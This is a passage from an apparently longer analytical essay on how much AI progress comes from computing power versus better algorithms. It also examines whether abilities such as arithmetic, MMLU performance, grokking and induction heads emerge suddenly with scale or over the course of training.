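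The data cannot rule out small jumps. Go programs typically lie almost 400 Elo points from the fitted line, which is more than the gain from a tenfold increase in computing, so a jump of a few hundred points could easily go unnoticed. The relation may not be a straight line either. When Thompson and colleagues fitted a power law, which also has no threshold, it explained 80% of the variation in chess, 63% in Go and 92% in three-day forecasts. These percentages are not strictly comparable with those for the straight line, but the power law seems to fit about as well overall and better for Go.

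### How far the regressions can be trusted

The main weakness of this evidence is that computing power and performance both rose over time. If computing power grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so regressing performance on that logarithm is almost the same as regressing it on the year. In the weather data, the year alone accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. Anything else that improved steadily, such as satellites or the equations in the models, would therefore appear to explain forecast accuracy nearly as well.

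Using changes instead of levels removes most of this problem, but the results are much weaker. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still show a statistically significant effect. Thompson and colleagues point out that this is a harsh test, because programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine. The chess figures are also hard to interpret, since there are 82 changes but only 31 programs in the main analysis.

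Thompson and colleagues argue for causation mainly from experiments within each field. The US weather service, for instance, tests whether a forecast improves when the computer runs for two hours instead of one, and uses the results to justify buying faster machines. The team that built Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, predicted before building it that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, close to the regression estimate of 242. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but only the chess prediction supports the size of the estimate.

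The oil result is probably the least reliable. The study started with four companies but dropped three, two because they had too few data points and one because its figures looked implausible. For BP, the estimates imply that computing raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points a year while the exhaustion of easy sites lowered it by 14. Over 20 years, those effects would add up to about 200 and 280 points, though a success rate can only range from 0% to 100%. The two effects are also very hard to separate, because both are steady trends and they nearly cancel.

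For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers but could extract the compute for only five systems. One of the five figures, for the first AlphaFold, is a guess based on a different program. They therefore added a second analysis of results from Rosetta@home, which predicts protein shapes on volunteers' computers. This is a much better test because the method stayed the same while the amount of computing changed. They describe the gains as 3% to 8% per tenfold increase in computing, but the fitted coefficients are only 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100.

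That is at most about a tenth of the 6.7 points in the main regression. The comparison is imperfect because Rosetta@home used the extra computing to search for a better answer, while AlphaFold used it mostly for training. Still, it suggests that most of the 6.7 points came from better methods that happened to use more computing. The same could be true of the other fields, where the line was also fitted to a series of different programs.

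### Large gains from modest compute

Translation has the clearest example of a large gain without more computing. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced a new network design, the Transformer, which was trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics cards. Training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a sixth of what Google's 2016 system used, but the Transformer scored 41.0 on the English–French benchmark, compared with 38.95 for Google's system. The better design gained about as much over the 2016 system as that system had gained over the phrase-based method.

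Better methods also improved the old design. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) reports that an improved version of the 2016 type of network, trained with newer techniques, scored about 2 points higher than the original and slightly higher than the Transformer. Training took about five days on 32 newer cards and used 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, almost the same amount of computation as the original. More text did not always help. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a Transformer reached 43.2 points after eight and a half hours of training on 16 machines, but adding a large collection of web text lowered the score to 42.1.

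In chess, too, progress depended on software as well as hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. With the right program, computers could therefore have overtaken the champion several years earlier.

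Weather forecasting no longer follows the fitted line. Thompson and colleagues used data ending in 2017, when better forecasts still required bigger computers. They mention a common goal of using boxes one kilometre wide, which would take 2,000 times as much computing. According to their line, that would improve three-day forecasts by about 1.1°F, and computing power would take 18 years to grow that much at the usual rate. The neural networks instead improved many forecasts while cutting the computing for each one about a thousandfold, although part of the computing had moved to producing the ERA5 archive.

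## How much of the progress came from resources and how much from ideas?

Better methods can partly substitute for faster machines, as they have in translation and weather forecasting. Writers disagree about how much credit ideas deserve for the surge in machine learning, and some give most of the credit to chip design or to the way researchers worked.

### The rival explanations

The best-known argument for resources is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). He observes that most researchers have worked as if the computing available to them would stay constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But within slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing becomes available, and general methods that can use it perform better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.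 The argument is still about which ideas succeed, because someone has to invent the methods that can use more computing.

People who give more credit to ideas argue that the neural networks of the 1980s needed technical improvements as well as faster machines. Speech recognition provides good evidence for this, since adding layers helped a great deal even without more weights. When Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 digit-reading network at its original size but with modern training techniques, its error rate fell by 60%, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024).

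Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, adds a third possibility, that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks fit this description in 2009 because they happened to suit graphics cards. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the argument to the present, warning that chips built for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect designs that would be better in the long run.

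Hooker's explanation is hard to test, because nobody has scaled up the ideas that lost. It also fits the start of the surge better than later years. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware design. By 2016 Google was running its translation network on chips of its own, so hardware design had begun to adapt to the method.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) credits the progress to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and holding open contests with a fixed task, a score and a public ranking. Where all three are free and immediate, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something, and publish the result for others to build on. Donoho thinks progress would have been striking even if deep learning had not taken off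 in 2012. Companies spent billions on salaries and computing to improve neural networks, and he argues that the same investment would have improved other methods similarly. He adds that a different kind of system that needed far less computing could have matched AlexNet's gain in the 2012 contest.

Donoho's explanation fits what happened after AlexNet, when most teams in the ImageNet contest switched to convolutional networks within a year. It is less convincing as an account of why the surge began when it did. Protein researchers already had a public archive and an open contest during the decade when their best scores barely moved. Donoho could reply that they still lacked easily reusable code, but several of the services he lists, such as Hugging Face, started only in the second half of the 2010s, well after the first successes in speech and image recognition.

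His argument also depends partly on resources. He estimates that the world's computing budget grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones appeared, and that graphics cards, new software and better organisation added another factor of 1,000. His alternative history also includes billions of dollars of investment in computing. If he is right, neural networks may not have been essential, but a large increase in computing might still have been.

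### Measuring ideas in units of compute

Only resources and algorithms can be measured in a common unit, so nearly all the measurements concern those two. The simplest experiment is to run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in 2020 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Ho and colleagues report that programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on modern hardware. Software and hardware had therefore contributed about equally to progress on that task.

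In machine learning, the usual measure of progress from ideas is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain error rate and a new one needs 25, the gain is 4.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to image recognition. They trained later networks on ImageNet until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations. GoogLeNet, for example, needed about 8 passes through the training pictures instead of AlexNet's 90, an 11-fold reduction. Each pass took about 2.6 times as many operations, so the total number of operations fell by a factor of 4.3.

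| Network | Cut in passes | Cut in operations per pass | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The compute needed to match AlexNet's score fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. In translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a network from three years earlier.

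The 44-fold figure depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. A small change to the training schedule often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

On an ordinary processor of 2012, AlexNet would have taken perhaps one and a half to three years to train. A 44-fold saving would cut that to two to four weeks, so with the methods of 2019 a team might not have needed a graphics card. A processor from the late 1990s might have taken about eight months. These estimates assume that the newer networks would have run as efficiently on old machines, which is doubtful. They also rely on ideas that people found by running many experiments on fast hardware. Hernandez and Brown link part of EfficientNet's gain to architecture search, in which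 a program tries many designs automatically.

They also combined their result with OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Algorithms improved about 25-fold in that time, so "effective compute" grew 7.5 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of that came from more compute and 20% from better algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown think 20% is probably too low, because their method measures gains only after some system has reached the chosen score. They suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing network to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. The 44-fold gain covers only what researchers achieved after AlexNet, not what made AlexNet possible, which seriously limits its use in explaining 2012.

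### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Ho and colleagues estimated the same quantity for language models, using 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by the loss, which for a language model is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They started from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size and training data:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

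N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to estimate. To allow for better algorithms, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2020 then behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same actual size and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates together show how fast better algorithms reduced the compute needed.

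The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a similar rate from 2014 to 2023 and got a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. They estimated that actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. By these estimates, compute supplied nearly 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. When they instead compared how much each factor had reduced the loss, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement to greater scale and 5–40% to algorithms.

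Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation "naive", and the 22,000-fold gain is even less reliable than the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. They never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two actual models. Their method also counts better training text as better algorithms. Models grew larger while algorithms improved, so the two effects are hard to separate, as they were in the regressions on chess and weather forecasting.

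### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They first ran ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removing or replacing one part at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed.

Most of the famous improvements were modest. A newer formula for the units' outputs gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a better way of telling the network each word's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside the network gave a 1.87-fold gain, and a newer rule for adjusting the weights gave a 1.67-fold gain. The choice of schedule for the size of those adjustments made less than 5% difference.

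The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with an early Transformer, gives a predicted total gain of a factor of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9 when they compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM. Including estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time brings the total to about 76, almost 300 times less than 22,000.

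Their explanation is that some gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text and fitted a power law to each. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, they got

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

where C is training compute in FLOP. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, or 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4, or 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. By the fitted exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Most of the other improvements gave much the same gain at every size they tested.

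Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split of compute between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

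The second row is the move from the Kaplan scaling law to the Chinchilla one, and its gain also grows with scale. Together, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues left out, may explain part of the difference.

The total of 3,360 is fragile because it depends on a long extrapolation. None of the models in the scaling experiments had more than 29 million parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of text, the largest took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 60,000 in compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would give totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines fixed at a point inside the tested range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence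 Explosion* (2026) quotes a total of 6,930 from the same project, about twice the current figure.

The comparison could also be unfair to either network. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and Transformers may do relatively better on longer ones. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute seems fairly solid within the tested range, but the size of that advantage at the scale of modern models is much less certain.

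### Why the credit does not divide cleanly

If an idea helps mainly at large scale, the gain comes from both the idea and the compute. Suppose an LSTM needs ten times as much compute as a Transformer to perform equally well at some starting level of compute, and this multiple grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The table shows how much compute the LSTM would need to match the Transformer.

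| | 1 unit of compute | 1,000 units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 1,000 |
| Transformer | 10 | about 145,000 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right is a 145,000-fold improvement. If the Transformer comes first, it contributes a factor of 10 and the extra compute contributes 14,500. If the compute comes first, it contributes 1,000 and the Transformer 145. On a logarithmic scale, the idea's share is therefore 19% in one order and 42% in the other. The second calculation by Ho and colleagues handles such cases by averaging the two shares, which here gives 31%, but the average is a convention, because the experiment doesn't determine a single true share.

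*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that an algorithm with a better exponent has the same effect as faster growth in compute. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, an LSTM needs about a 24-fold increase in compute to match what a Transformer gains from a tenfold increase. The advantage of this one invention therefore grew as compute budgets grew, but someone who assumes that algorithms give the same gain at every scale would mistake that for algorithms improving year after year.

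The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their weights for each piece of text. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays twofold.

Newer estimates have not settled the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from many benchmarks and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The range around that estimate runs from no improvement to 50-fold, and there was too little data to test whether the rate depends on scale. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Since 2025, AI systems have also contributed to the research, which makes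 it harder to separate ideas from computing.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that the answer differs between frontier models and less capable ones. Compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithms shared by all developers gave only a 7.5-fold gain, so compute mostly explains why the best models improved. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, and ideas can explain much of that fall.

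The 8,000-fold figure may still be compatible with the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that small models gained less than 100-fold. The larger number is a maximum, and it includes everything that distinguishes one developer's model from another's. The small models in the experiments were also far smaller than almost any language model in use today.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales but offer a different reason for it. They contrast two simple models, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

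- capability = A × T
- capability = min(A, T) × T

In the first, better algorithms always help, while in the second they help only until A reaches T, after which progress stops unless compute grows. The evidence from LSTMs and Transformers seems to fit the second better. But perhaps researchers found ideas that help at large scale because growing compute made those ideas worth looking for. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for, and found, ways to get more out of small training runs.

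The history of speech recognition fits this reply, since researchers took up large neural networks only when graphics cards made them practical. Growth in compute can therefore affect which ideas people develop, as well as how useful those ideas are. This makes it even harder to divide the credit between resources and ideas, and it counts against the assumption that the right method already existed and only needed faster machines.

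The image networks provide some further evidence that researchers find ways to save compute when they have a reason to. Engineers designed MobileNet and ShuffleNet for phones, where computing is scarce, and these designs raised the gain over AlexNet from 4.3 to 25. But the engineers could still train and compare their designs on powerful machines, so this is little evidence of how fast ideas would have come if everyone's computing had stayed at its 1995 level.

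## Do abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale?

The records for chess, Go and weather forecasting are too coarse to rule out jumps in individual abilities. A better test is to keep the method fixed and vary only the size of the network or the amount of data. For one very simple network, theory gives the exact location of the jump. For language models, researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the jumps are real.

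### A network with an exact threshold

The simple network is a perceptron with N weights, each either +1 or −1. It multiplies each of its N inputs by the matching weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random examples. Another, the student, must find weights that reproduce all these labels, then use those weights to label new examples.

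As the number of examples grows, the error of an ideal student falls for a while and then drops abruptly to zero. Géza Györgyi calculated in 1990 that this drop happens at about 1.245 examples per weight. With a million weights, the student would still make many mistakes after 1.2 million examples and none after 1.3 million. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) found the same kind of drop. These calculations used methods from physics that lacked a rigorous proof. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) later proved that the drop exists and put it at about 1.249 examples per weight.

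There are 2^N possible students, and each example rules out those that give the wrong answer. Below the threshold, exponentially many students still fit every example, while above it only the teacher does, according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025). A rough count shows why the change is abrupt. If a student has a fraction δ of its weights wrong, it mislabels a new example with probability

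ε = arccos(1 − 2δ) ÷ π.

After αN examples, the expected number of such students that still fit is about

e^(N × [H(δ) + α ln(1 − ε)]), where H(δ) = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ).

H(δ) reflects the number of ways to choose which weights are wrong. Because N is large, the result is enormous if the bracket is positive and practically zero if it is negative. Once α passes 1.448, the bracket is negative for every wrong student. The true threshold is lower because a few unusual sets of examples leave very many students, which inflates the average.

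In this count, the last wrong students to be ruled out have about 15% of their weights wrong and mislabel a quarter of new examples. Students closer to the teacher are ruled out earlier, because there are far fewer of them and because even 1% wrong weights produce about 6% wrong answers. The error therefore drops to zero without passing through small values.

The result doesn't carry over directly to large networks, mainly because their weights vary almost continuously. This means some students are always very close to the teacher, so the error can shrink gradually. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found that in this case the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Barbier and colleagues also found a smooth decline for a perceptron whose weights could take more than two values.

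The jump also assumes an ideal student, and no computer can check 2^N candidates. The practical method that Barbier and colleagues analysed becomes perfect only above 1.493 examples per weight, and they know of no efficient method that does better. They also studied a rule in which the answer depends on how far the total is from zero. The ideal student jumps from guessing to perfect accuracy on this rule at one example per weight, but an ordinary network with two hidden layers learned it only approximately, even with far more examples.

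Language also differs because no teacher network of known design produces it. The threshold is a ratio of examples to weights, so a larger perceptron needs proportionally more examples. Even for perceptrons, then, there is no fixed amount of data or compute at which learning starts to work.

### The jumps in language models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose well above chance.

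On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² FLOP or less, but did much better when trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

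The models are too far apart in scale to show how abrupt these rises were. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used 13 times as much training compute as the 13-billion-parameter version, and there was no version between them. A score that climbed steadily over that range would look like a jump on the graph. The climb might also seem sudden to users, since the training compute of frontier models has recently grown 13-fold in about 19 months.

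Increasing scale was sometimes enough where experts had expected to need a new design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM lacked the major design changes they had suggested, but it beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Wei and colleagues note that better data or training can lower the scale an ability requires. For example, they report that extra training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only a much larger one. Another group soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters outperformed the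 largest GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark despite using less compute.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose a model's loss on each digit of an answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The model gets one digit right with probability e^(−loss), and a five-digit answer right with that probability raised to the fifth power. Probabilities multiply in the same way in any task with several steps that must all succeed.

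| Loss per digit | One digit right | All five digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% |
| 0.15 | 86% | 47% |
| 0.075 | 93% | 69% |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested how the scoring method affects results, using GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Scores for four- and five-digit answers jumped as model size increased when only fully correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits would have to change to correct them.

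They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance. This is hard to detect with a short test, because a model that gets 0.2% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about four times out of five.

Many of the cases that Wei and colleagues collected came from BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none. This evidence is weaker if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. As a more direct test, they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options, and the jumps disappeared.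 They also produced new jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

Their explanation seems less complete for multiple-choice tests than for arithmetic. The answer to a single question changes from wrong to right when the model gives the correct option the highest probability, but the average score over many questions jumps only if many answers change at about the same model size.

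The two sides disagree more about what counts as an ability than about the data. Wei and colleagues had themselves checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. They argued that this did not explain the jumps in scores or let anyone predict where they would occur.

### Jumps that remain under finer scoring

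One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that users often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. The jump in the exact score therefore matters to these users, even if the underlying skill grew gradually. But a threshold in usefulness doesn't show that the model learned anything suddenly.

In a stronger reply, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's training loss with its scores on 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and school mathematics problems in each language), every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

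Du and colleagues found the same pattern on the two exams when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they warn that this need not mean better performance on the task. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, but the model is no better at identifying the correct answer. This weakens the LaMDA result, which relied on the Brier score.

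Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise once the loss fell below 2.2, but gradually rather than suddenly. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about equally well, so performance depended on how far training had reduced the loss, whether through a larger model or more text. The value of 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their way of splitting it into tokens.

It is unclear why four different tests should share a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that part of the gain on MMLU comes when a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format. But a reading test with a similar format improved from the start, and the mathematics problems were not multiple-choice. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests are simply harder.

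### Abrupt changes during training

Some abilities appear suddenly within one training run, while the network's size stays the same. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. A network soon learned its training problems but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new problems rose sharply to 100%, as Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

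Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, analysed 466 runs and reports that changes to the training method altered the amount of training needed for grokking by up to about 100-fold. A team could therefore miss an ability by using the wrong settings, as well as by running out of computer time.

Another example is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Transformers contain attention heads, components that select which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it there. It depends on a previous-token head, which links each word to the one before it.

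Howe looked for induction heads in saved copies of Pythia, a family of public language models. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, a Pythia model predicted the second half of a repeated random sequence hardly better than the first. In the next saved copy, at about 2.1 billion tokens, it gave the correct token roughly 16,000 times as much probability. The change took at most 0.3% of the training run. The scoring method can't explain the jump, because probability is continuous.

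The models had between 70 and 410 million parameters, and the jump came after the same number of training tokens in all of them. By then, training the largest model had taken about six times as much compute as training the smallest. Under these particular settings, the threshold was therefore an amount of training text rather than an amount of compute.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what changes inside a model at such a jump. It used ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, each with different random starting weights. The ability to continue a repeated pattern appeared abruptly, but at different points in training for different models, and earlier on average in larger ones. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all 20 models of the two largest sizes did.

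They then copied attention patterns from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were the missing part and that the rest of the network was nearly ready.

An artificial task suggests why the patterns form so suddenly. The network received 16 random bits, and each of its outputs had to indicate whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd. Attending to only two of the three doesn't help, because odd and even remain equally likely until the third is known. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped whenever the network found another group of three. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention towards the correct bits, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately.

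### Identical runs with different results

Chance also affects whether a network learns an ability. The random seed, a number the programmer supplies, determines the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers, using hundreds of random seeds, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

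A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%.

| Network size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily with size, but anyone who trains one network per size sees only scores of 5% or 90%. The first success has a 20% chance of coming at size 1, a 32% chance at size 2, and a 29% chance at size 4. Two laboratories could therefore report thresholds that differ by a factor of four, even though at any given size both laboratories' networks have the same chance of success.

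Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum size. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so an estimate from a single series of runs would probably have been too high.

Retraining large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an existing family of models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training with 80 random seeds. The training text mixed news with questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the half-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around chance or better. Models with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently at 10%.

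This is only indirect evidence about models trained from scratch. The main difference between the groups was also fairly superficial. Blind guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the models near zero were failing to answer in the required format, and their scores are a poor measure of their knowledge.

### Attempts to forecast the jumps

Howe tried to forecast when induction would appear in a given run. The main experiment used 30 two-layer Transformers that differed only in their seeds, trained on an artificial language. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The previous-token head formed earlier, and the 30 runs formed it in almost the same order as they later developed induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). Its formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run. The training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

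Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the jump fell within that window in all 15 of the other runs. Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it. The forecast was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

The warning time did not stay fixed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving either the size of the weight adjustments or the number of examples per step more than doubled the gap between the warning and the jump. A proportional rule worked better, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the warning step. It succeeded in all five further runs, but it allowed induction to appear anywhere from 1.11 to 1.36 times the warning step. For a warning at step 5,500, that window is almost 1,400 steps wide, while the original 30 runs had a spread of 1,750 steps, so this success is much less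 impressive than the earlier ones.

The simple warning also gave false alarms. Howe built a language in which the previous-token head was useful for other reasons, and trained ten networks in which induction could not form. The warning went off in all ten. The false alarms disappeared when an early improvement in behaviour was also required.

The method needs a known precursor, and Howe tested it on only one ability, in small networks. For one set of grokking tasks, Howe found no forecasting method with an acceptable rate of false alarms. Developers of the largest models also can't easily check for false alarms, because they usually train only one model of each kind and have no comparison runs in which the ability is blocked.

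Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, worked with larger models, but they forecast test scores rather than when an ability would first appear. They reasoned that a model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probabilities to the key steps of a correct solution. So they measured how well 18 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, predicted the text of solutions written by stronger models. On tests left out of the fitting, their ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on loss on ordinary web text.

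The low correlation for ordinary loss limits how widely the threshold of 2.2 applies. Loss predicted scores well among models that Du and colleagues trained on the same text, but it predicts them poorly across models from different developers. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues used early stages of training to predict accuracy at up to 18 times the compute, with about half the error of earlier methods. Their method could help researchers anticipate a rise that exact scoring does not show, but only if they have already chosen the right test and have good solutions to it.

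### Which jumps are real?

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a jump that comes from scoring. Anyone who had scored each digit separately in the smaller models could have estimated when whole answers would become common. Induction heads really do appear abruptly, and Howe could predict this in small networks because earlier researchers had worked out what comes before it. Grokking is also real, but forecasts of it have been less reliable. MMLU is harder to classify. Its bend still appears under some continuous measures, but the answer format and the wide spacing of the models probably made the original jump look sharper than it was.

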